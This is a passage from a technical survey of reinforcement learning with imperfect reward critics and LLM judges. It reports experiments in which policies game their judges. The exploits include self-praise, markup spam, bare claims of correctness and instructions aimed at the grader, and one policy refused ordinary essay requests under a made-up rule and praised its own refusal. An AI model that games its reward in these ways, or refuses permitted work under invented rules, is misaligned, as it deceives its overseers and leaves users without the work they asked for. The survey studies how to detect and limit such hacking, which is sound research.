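These losses are relative to training on clean data, so they don't by themselves show that the noisy runs did harm. The model trained entirely on wrong references beat its starting point when it had one attempt at each problem, and fell below it only when it had several. But a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box did as well or better, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from better mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, and correct rewards by 29.1. The gains from random rewards didn't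 carry over to the Llama and OLMo2 models. A rising score from a Qwen model on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the critic was accurate enough.

### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Work on game-playing agents raised concerns about false positives earlier. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a vision-language critic in three games where the ordinary reward is very rare. The critic rewarded the agent for following a list of instructions that an expert had written for each game. The team fine-tuned the critic on expert play and compared it with using no critic and with a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, regardless of the instructions.

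| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Critic | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Critic with the team's remedy | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Critic with remedy, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The plain critic made the agent worse than no critic in all three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first task is to fetch a key and leave the room, the agent received rewards for falling off cliffs. The critic compared embeddings by cosine similarity, and it gave high scores even when the recording ran backwards or the instruction began with "do not".

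To separate the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built artificial critics from the true subgoals. One critic failed to reward some subgoals, while the other rewarded them all but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at scattered places on the map. The false rewards hurt more than the missed ones. This makes sense when rewards are rare, since a missed reward leaves the agent no worse off than before, while a false one draws it somewhere useless.

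The comparison is uneven because Huang and colleagues varied false negatives as a share of the subgoals and false positives as a share of the map. Suppose a map has 1,000 places and 10 subgoals worth 1 each. Removing the reward for 10% of the subgoals lowers the total by 1, while adding a false reward of 0.1 at 10% of the places raises it by 10. The test shows that many small false rewards can do a lot of harm, but not that one false positive does more harm than one false negative. Huang and colleagues also say that such difficult tasks may exaggerate the effect.

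Their remedy, BiMI, makes the critic stricter. The agent gets a reward only if the similarity passes a high threshold, and only once for each instruction. The program also subtracts how often the critic accepted that instruction in the previous round of play:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat{q}] - f,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the threshold and $f$ is the share of steps at which the critic accepted the instruction. If the critic accepts "climb the ladder" at 60% of steps, the reward falls to 0.4, and if it accepts it at 5% of steps, the reward is 0.95. Frequent acceptance is a warning sign because each instruction describes something that should happen rarely. The team set $\hat{q}$ using only examples of correct behaviour, which limits how many successes the critic misses but not how many failures it accepts.

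Reducing the critic's false positives with BiMI tripled the agent's score in Minigrid, but the agent still did much better with the novelty bonus alone. Adding the corrected critic to the bonus helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, barely helped in Minigrid, and seriously hurt performance in Crafter.

### Judges at 81% and 92%

Gupta and Joshi report that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it, which seems to answer the question directly. The result comes from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models and rules can compare an answer with a reference. It has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and at least two people checked every label.

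The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on mathematics problems. They ran the training separately with rewards from each of four judges and from a rule-based program called math-verify. Because half the test answers are right, $J$ is twice the accuracy minus 1.

| Source of reward | Accuracy on VerifyBench | $J$ on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.95% | 0.22 |
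| math-verify | 66.95% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.80% | 0.90 |

The two figures in the survey are the accuracies of two judges, and the team tested no judge with an accuracy between them, so the turning point for this policy could be at 82% or at 91%. Yan and colleagues also word the result more cautiously, saying that the best two judges gave significant gains and that weaker ones "may even degrade the model's capability".

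Every $J$ in the table is positive, so if the errors had been random, none of these judges should have made the policy worse. A judge with a $J$ of 0.62 should have improved it at a reasonable speed. If the weaker judges did cause harm, their errors probably had a pattern, which fits Yan and colleagues' explanation that these judges introduced "substantial bias". Or they may have made more errors on this policy's answers than on the test answers, which came from 22 other models.

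Math-verify's results show why the benchmark figures don't transfer to training. VerifyBench divides its questions equally among numerical, expression, multiple-choice and text answers. Math-verify scored 85.6% on numerical answers and 51.6% on text, which is barely better than guessing. A policy trained on problems with numerical answers would therefore be graded much more accurately than the 66.95% average suggests. Zhu and Kang also used math-verify for their rewards, and their policy improved when the reference answers were correct.

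### Opening a drawer

The best evidence for robots comes from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), which trained vision-language models to score robot videos on a scale of 1 to 5. Most recordings of robots show successes, so the team created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the task was to clean the pot. Training the smaller model without these examples raised its average error from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

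They then used their larger, eight-billion-parameter model to improve a policy on a real robot arm. The policy already had some ability from earlier training. For comparison, they repeated the training with rewards from a person and from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model also trained on robotics data. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts.

| Source of reward | Average error on the team's benchmark | Toy monkey onto a towel | Drawer opened |
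|---|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 0 by definition | 75% | 90% |

With 20 attempts, 80% is 16 successes and 90% is 18, a difference that could easily be chance. The lead over Gemini is more convincing because it is large on both tasks. Gemini also made basic mistakes, such as giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that had left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. But the policy trained on Gemini's scores still opened the drawer much more often than before, so a critic that makes obvious mistakes can be useful.

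Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether more accurate critics are generally more useful. They trained policies on three tasks with critics of different accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a critic's accuracy on held-out videos and the policy's success. But the critics were all versions of one model, either the original or one saved at a different stage of fine-tuning. The correlation shows that more training of the same kind made the critic more useful, but not that accuracy can rank critics built in different ways.

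A critic's average error over many robots is a poor guide to its error on a particular one. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark of real robots, RoboReward's average error is 0.665, compared with 0.892 for the original Qwen3-VL-8B, but its error on one two-armed robot is 1.394, about twice its average. RoboReward also did worse than the original model in Gumbsch and colleagues' simulator, which suggests that lower error on a benchmark doesn't always carry over to other settings.

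### Why one threshold can't hold for every task

A judge's accuracy depends on how often the policy is right, as well as on the judge's two error rates. If the policy is right 10% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones is 81% accurate. A judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but the policy can't learn from it because every answer gets the same reward.

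This also affects real tests. Yan and colleagues made a harder version of VerifyBench from answers on which five strong models had disagreed, and 70.9% of those answers are wrong. Qwen3-4B scores 92.00% on the ordinary test and math-verify scores 66.95%. On the harder test, math-verify leads by 76.00% to 72.40%, partly because it tends to reject answers. Rejecting every answer would have scored 70.9%, only 5.1 points below math-verify and 1.5 below Qwen3-4B.

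A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. Without the reference answers, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 92.00% to 74.40%, well below the level at which judges helped in the training runs. Wang's mathematics judge and judges of essays work without a reference, so the result at 92% is weak evidence about them.

Large differences in accuracy can also have small effects. Gupta and Joshi mention a trained checker that was far more accurate than math-verify but improved the policy trained with it by only 0.8 points. They also mention a checklist-based judge that scored below specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. A higher score helps only if the extra correct verdicts are on answers that the policy gives.

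A more useful test is to label a sample of the policy's own answers, measure both of the critic's error rates, and read the false positives for common features. The sample has to be larger than one might expect. If the policy is right 10% of the time, 200 answers include only about 20 right ones, so a measured true-positive rate of 0.9 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The false-positive rate, measured on the other 180, would be accurate to within about 6 points, and it usually matters more on hard questions.

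## What happens when a policy is optimised against a fixed critic?

A frozen critic makes the same mistakes throughout training, while training moves the policy towards whatever the critic scores highly. If some wrong answers score as well as right ones, the policy can end up writing mostly such wrong answers. In experiments with language-model judges, this began anywhere from about a dozen to nearly five hundred steps into training. More accurate judges and some changes to the training algorithm tend to limit the damage.

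### How a mistake spreads

A mistake spreads only if the policy produces it, the critic accepts it, and the answer containing it scores above the average of its group. Training then makes similar answers more common in the next batch, and the critic accepts those too. This growth is easy to miss at first. If an exploit starts in 0.1% of answers and each update multiplies its odds by 1.1, it appears in about 10% of answers after 50 updates and 93% after 100.

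Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The noise averages out over many answers, like the random errors in the previous section, but the bias doesn't. By their definition, reward hacking is happening when the average bias rises while the average true quality stays flat or falls.

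Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the judge adds 0.5 to the worst one because it praises itself, raising its score to 0.8. GRPO then gives the worst answer an advantage of 1.32 and the best one only 0.15. If all four answers praised themselves, the bonus would cancel and the best answer would have the highest advantage, 1.16. Training therefore stops favouring self-praise once every answer contains it, but nothing in training removes the self-praise.

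### Adding a known bias to a judge

In ordinary training, nobody can observe true quality directly or separate the judge's bias from it, so the team added a known bias. In their set-up, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if it finds one chosen feature. Both judges use the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns from the total, while the team track the first judge's score separately as a stand-in for true quality. They tested four features (particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a set format) on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions.

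The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. Its total score kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which this hacking began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An odds ratio above 1 means that good answers were more likely than poor ones to have the feature.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
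|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to occur in good answers. The team's explanation is that training reinforces the feature along with those answers, so the policy soon produces it often enough for the bonus to matter. Six runs are too few to rule out other causes, such as how often the policy used each feature at the start. The team itself suspects that the other two combinations showed no hacking because the features were too rare.

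Once an exploit has begun, how fast it spreads seems to depend on how hard it is to produce. Qwen3-4B produced the words, the blessings or the self-praise at least 95% of the time when a prompt asked for them directly, but the set format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only exploit that spread slowly after it began.

Hacking also reduced the policy's real ability. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, training without the bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three hacked policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On the health benchmark, training without the bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the hacked policies scored 36.1, 43.2 and 44.4. Two of those scores are above the starting score, so a policy can exploit its judge and still improve slightly on a benchmark.

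### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

A policy can also exploit an unaltered judge's own biases. Wang, whose study supplied the earlier example of a judge accepting a wrong sum, trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Wang combined the two policies with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to make 12 pairs, and trained the policy in each pair with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps. The judges stayed frozen and had no reference answers.

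The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairs for which he recorded it. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, for example, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%. But accuracy on those problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any pair, and in some it fell a great deal. The table covers the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

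| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |

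The AUC is the probability that the judge gives a random right answer a higher score than a random wrong one. Each judge's cut is the score that 80% of right answers passed before training. At this cut, Qwen2.5-3B started with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.27. The false-positive rate then tripled because the policy learned to write the kinds of wrong answer that this judge accepts. If the judge's errors had been random, the policy would have improved at about half the normal speed.

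Wang tested whether the training recipe could work by replacing the judges' rewards with a rule that checked the final answer. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on 500 new problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' rewards had held it back. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so the recipe itself may explain why its accuracy didn't rise under the judges. The recipe doesn't explain the large losses in the table, since the same policy still scored 32% at step 150 under the rule.

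Accuracy on the training problems, by contrast, rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. During training, the policy samples its answers at random, and it gets fewer right this way than if it always picks the most probable next token. Wang checked four pairs at step 50 and found that most of the rise came from the policy more often sampling the answers that were already most probable. With Qwen2.5-3B as judge, the larger policy gained 0.23 in accuracy on sampled answers but only 0.035 when it picked the most probable tokens, so the gain on sampled answers is weak evidence that the judge was teaching it mathematics.

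### What makes a judge easier to exploit

Wang measures the depth of the hacking as the share of the available room that the false-positive rate has used up:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

Here $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. For the smaller policy, $h$ levelled off at 0.37 with Qwen2.5-7B and at 0.98 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and this final depth is −0.69, so policies tended to exploit better judges less deeply. The interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14), and Wang chose this measure of depth after seeing some of the results. Still, the larger judge did better within each of the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Size alone is a poor guide across families, since the three judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

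Other researchers have argued that hacking depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy, not just on the judge. Wang tested this with two pairs: a 0.5B policy with a 3B judge, and a 1.5B policy with a 7B judge. The relative gap is larger in the first pair, so $h$ should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 there, but it took about 26 steps, compared with about 90 in the second pair.

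This comparison is evidence against the gap, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Wang calculates the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, and he tested only two policies, so the policy's accuracy takes only two values. Judges therefore fall in nearly the same order by gap as by AUC. He also didn't test a judge that is clearly worse at mathematics than its policy. The one judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solves 58.5% of the problems, compared with 61% for the policy.

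### Predicting which exploit comes first

The answers that got past Wang's judges were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong step. Some judges also accept answers that contain no mathematics at all, such as stray symbols, bare claims to be correct, or instructions aimed at the grader, even when they have the reference answer to compare with. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of 14 such patterns a policy would exploit first. Their predictor is called exposure, and it is the number of accepted answers of a given kind that one training step should produce:

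$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern.

In one of their runs, the policy had two such patterns. The first asserts that the answer is correct on the strength of the writer's expertise. It made up 2.13% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The second claims that a proof exists without giving one. It made up 0.59% of answers, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The exposures are

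$$256 \cdot 0.0213 \cdot 0.61 = 3.33 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 256 \cdot 0.0059 \cdot 0.90 = 1.36$$

The first pattern began to spread at step 60. The policy wrote the second much less often, and it had not spread by the end of the run at step 300. Someone who tested only the judge would have worried more about the second pattern.

The main experiment used seven judges, and the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. Exposure also predicted fairly well when an exploit would appear. It took roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, as expected if a pattern needs a fairly constant number of rewards before it takes hold. The actual numbers ranged from 234 to 804.

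A judge's overall accuracy did little to predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate, yet the policy exploited it in one run of three. The fine-tuned judge graded real attempts better but accepted more of the empty ones.

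Blocking a known exploit didn't help much either. In four repeat runs, the team added a rule that rejected one pattern outright, and each time the policy exploited another. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally spread first, the next exploit appeared only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure identified the first exploit in three of the four runs.

Lyu and colleagues planted all these patterns in the data used to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning, which limits what their results show about ordinary training. They did so because the policy otherwise produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one. In the main runs, the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.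 By the timing rule, exploitation at an exposure of 0.03 would take around 10,000 steps, but nobody has tested the rule anywhere near that far. In six later runs, the team planted only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data in total, and exposure correctly predicted which would be exploited first every time.

Wang planted no exploits, yet in most pairs the policy exploited its judge within a few dozen steps. The exposure formula may explain this. Each step produced 64 answers. With the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, about 76% of these were wrong at first, and the judge accepted 27% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepted about 13 wrong answers per step, along with about 12 right ones. Ordinary mistakes are so common that a judge without a reference answer rewards many of them from the start, whereas a policy may never produce an unusual exploit in a short run.

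### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues grouped their problems by how often the untrained policy solved them in eight attempts, counting one or two solves as hard and five to seven as easy. With planted patterns, the policy exploited its judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems.

GRPO's advantages explain much of the difference. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

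$$\hat{A} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the critic accepts only one of the eight sampled answers, that answer gets a normalised advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. On a hard problem, the policy rarely finds the right answer, so an accepted exploit is often the only accepted answer in its group, and training reinforces it strongly. The exploit gets less reinforcement on an easy problem, where the critic also accepts several correct answers.

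Rejected answers matter as well. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is approximately

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The judge accepted one pattern 61% of the time. If the judge accepts 21% of all answers, which is typical of the hard problems, the pattern's average advantage is 0.98, so it spreads. If the judge accepts 64%, which is typical of the easy problems, the average advantage is −0.06, so the pattern does slightly worse than the policy's ordinary answers and training gradually removes it.

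But an engineer can't leave out the hard problems, because the policy most needs to learn those. The experiment also doesn't completely isolate difficulty, because the two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources and the team did not train on hard and easy problems from a single source.

### Judges that reason before they score

One way to improve a judge is to have it write out its reasoning before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on open-ended requests such as essays and advice. No rule can grade these, so they used scores from a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold reward. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, some with reasoning and some without, and then used each as a frozen judge to train three policies.

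Every judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking. The policies' scores from the training judge approached 9, the maximum, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, both scores rose together, and the gpt-oss-120b score was still rising late in training.

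The 4B judge with reasoning produced policies with much higher gold scores than the 14B judge without reasoning did. Their scores on a test set would not have revealed this difference, because the 4B judge agreed slightly less with gpt-oss-120b. It scored 85.94 and the 14B judge scored 87.82, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, however, they found that one of the best-scoring policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing its task. It refused ordinary requests, made up a rule that forbade them, and then added a note praising its own refusal. All 100 answers they inspected followed this strategy. When asked for an essay on good habits, for example, the policy refused, and the judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the refusal a high score. The team rewrote the judge's prompt several times to warn against this strategy, but the judge still didn't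 detect it.

The policies trained with reasoning judges were therefore better only as scored by another language model. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the eight-billion-parameter policy close to OpenAI's o3. A second policy, trained on pairwise verdicts, learned to insert extra requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

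The reasoning judges' training may explain why both scores rose together. The judges whose policies scored well with gpt-oss-120b had learned from its written reasoning as well as its scores. Judges trained by reinforcement learning on the scores alone also reasoned, but their policies scored badly with gpt-oss-120b. A small judge that learns to copy the larger model's reasoning may also copy its errors, so both would overrate the same answers. The experiment can't confirm this, because language models were its only measure of quality.

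Policies did score better on the same gold measure when their judges reasoned more. Policies trained with a judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning hacked it more severely than those trained with one that wrote about 200, and policies trained with judges that wrote nearly 1,000 had the highest gold scores on average. Giving a judge without reasoning a rubric from gpt-oss-120b for each request raised its agreement from 87.82 to 89.72, but the policy still hacked it.

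### Keeping the policy close to where it started

Another approach leaves the judge alone and limits how the policy can change. The standard way to do this is a KL penalty, which subtracts a measure of how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the one it started as:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

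The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where the weight $\beta$ is a hyperparameter. Suppose the starting policy writes an exploit 0.1% of the time, and the judge scores it 0.5 higher than every other answer. The best policy writes the exploit 0.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, 13% with $\beta = 0.1$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.05$. (GRPO rescales rewards, so its exact values would differ.) A strong penalty (large $\beta$) keeps the exploit rare, but it equally holds back a genuinely better answer that scores the same 0.5 higher.

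Experiments disagree about how well a KL penalty prevents reward hacking. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the judge at every one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a large benefit on GSM8K. A 1.5B policy trained on a judge's scores fell from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. Their judge had the reference answer, and the starting policy can often produce a right answer on GSM8K. On open-ended requests, the judge may have more weaknesses that the policy can exploit without moving far from its starting point. This might explain the difference, but neither team tested it.

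Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals, so that the penalty limited how far the policy moved in each stage of training, rather than in total. On a summarising task, this raised the share of summaries that the gold reward model scored above human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1% for a policy with one billion parameters. Resetting helped in three of the four models they tried, and lowering $\beta$ alone didn't work as well.

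### Steering away from steep rewards

Their main proposal, gradient regularisation, starts from the idea that exploits are often fragile. A judge may give a wrong answer a high score because of some odd formatting, and a slightly different answer would lose it. True quality should change more smoothly. The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights would raise the average reward fastest, and its length shows how steep the rise is. The method subtracts the squared length from the objective:

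$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \gamma \, \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

The exact gradient of this penalty would take a lot of computation, so the program estimates it. It calculates $\nabla J$, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, calculates the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one set of runs, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds needed to write the answers.

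| Training on GSM8K | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty for both policies, although the team report repeated runs only for the smaller one. It still did worse than a simple rule-based reward, even though the judge had access to the reference answer. In the unpenalised runs, the policy got undeserved high scores from the judge by producing large amounts of brackets and markup, and the gradient norm rose as this hacking began. An engineer could monitor that rise without a gold reward.

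The mathematical argument for gradient regularisation assumes that actions are continuous and that true quality changes smoothly between neighbouring ones. Text doesn't clearly meet either condition, and one wrong digit can ruin a solution. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour exploits where the reward doesn't change sharply. If a judge accepts almost any fluent solution, as some of Wang's did, small changes of wording barely affect the score. Gradient regularisation might then do nothing, or even help the exploit, but nobody has tried it on Wang's pairs.

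Both penalties also bring back some of the tuning that critics otherwise save. Their strengths, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, are new hyperparameters, and in instruction-following experiments the team searched for the best value of each for every policy size. To choose between values, an engineer needs a measure of success that the policy isn't trained on, because the judge's score would be highest for the setting that allows the most hacking.

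### Auditing before training

An exposure audit takes much less compute than a failed run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of what one run produces, and counted each pattern. They then measured how often the judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems. If a pattern never appears in the 4,000 answers, its exposure is probably below 0.19, which implies an onset after about 1,500 steps under the timing rule. Ruling out onset during a longer run would require a larger sample.

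The audit can also help people choose a judge. Of two Qwen models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of the empty patterns on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of them on at most 1.5%. But an audit only covers patterns that someone thought to look for. The scores of Liu and colleagues' policies rose quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and few people would have thought to test for a made-up rule against writing essays.

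For ordinary mistakes, the judge's AUC on the policy's own answers may be a better guide. Wang compared it with a more elaborate predictor on three new judges, fixing both predictions before training. Only the AUC ranked the judges correctly, but a random ranking of three judges would be correct one time in six.

### Catching hacking in the logs

Since an audit can miss an exploit, it also makes sense to check the policy's answers during training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads CHERRL's training logs and compares early answers with late ones, looking for a feature that has become common among high-scoring answers. The agent was given the total scores but not the separate bonus. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs, with an average timing error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that read the logs one step at a time each missed it in three runs. Each run had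 a single added bias, which is probably easier to spot than the mixture of biases in an unaltered judge.

A second judge can help if it has different weaknesses. In Wang's experiments, wrong answers that had got past the 1.5B Qwen judge were hardly more likely than before to get past a Llama judge, while those that had got past the larger Qwen judges were somewhat more likely to. But Liu and colleagues' policy deceived gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 with the same strategy it used on its training judge, and the team discovered this strategy by reading the answers.

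## What drifts during training, the policy or the critic?

The policy and the critic can both drift. A frozen critic applies the same standard throughout a run, but the policy can learn to repeat, across many prompts, behavior that the critic rewarded by mistake in a few. It can also start writing answers unlike those engineers used to check the critic. The critic itself can change if its host updates the model or engineers retrain it during the run. The reward curve alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

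### A policy that stopped naming capitals

Critics that reject right answers, like those that accept wrong ones, can change a policy in ways that nobody intended. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. They ran 814 training runs on two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with a KL penalty. A standard run took 120 steps, about five passes through its 750 training questions.

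In one set of training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, but the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected 11 of the 12 at its strictest setting. Yue and Vance then tested the trained policy on former states that hadn't appeared in training. Llama had answered 187 of these questions correctly before training, and it now replied "I don't know" to 98% of those. For example, it had named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples before training, but declined to answer afterward. It still named almost all the capitals of present-day states.

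The policy could still answer most of the questions it had refused. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain how this habit forms. Suppose seven of eight samples say "Rome", the eighth says "I don't know", and the judge rejects "Rome". The rewards are seven zeros and one 0.5, so "I don't know" gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a lone right answer worth 1 would get. For the capital of the Roman Republic, the judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right, but a rejection at 96% trains the policy the same way as a rejection at 1%.

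### The effect of a strict cut

The judge rejected answers that it scored at 96% because the cutoff was 98%. Yue and Vance set it that high because, at the default cutoff of 50%, the judge accepted 80% of Llama's answers, including about half of the wrong ones, and the policy learned to answer nearly everything. The table shows the results on new questions as the cutoff rose. True reward is the training reward recalculated with the correct answers and multiplied by 100.

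| Grader for Llama | Wrong answers per 100 questions | "I don't know" per 100 | True reward | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11 | 10 | 83.7 | 2% |
| Judge, cut at 0.500 | 18 | 1 | 81.7 | 0% |
| Judge, cut at 0.798 | 6 | 26 | 81.0 | 42% |
| Judge, cut at 0.940 | 2 | 48 | 74.3 | 88% |
| Judge, cut at 0.982 | 0.4 | 61 | 69.0 | 98% |

An engineer would probably choose the cut of 0.798, because the judge then accepts about as many answers as the answer key does, and the policy earns almost the same true reward as at the default cut with a third as many wrong answers. But the policy has already stopped naming an average of 42% of the capitals. The size of that loss is uncertain, since the five runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With two of the other judges, the policy lost only 3% and 7% of the capitals at the equivalent cut.

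A strict cut makes some wrong rejections unavoidable. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{A}{\rho}\right)$$

of the right ones. Llama's answers were right 83% of the time, and at the strictest cut the judge accepted 37%, so even a perfectly informed grader would have had to reject about 55% of the right answers. The judge rejected 56%. Almost all of its wrong rejections were therefore the price of strictness, and the judge's own errors mainly affected which right answers it rejected.

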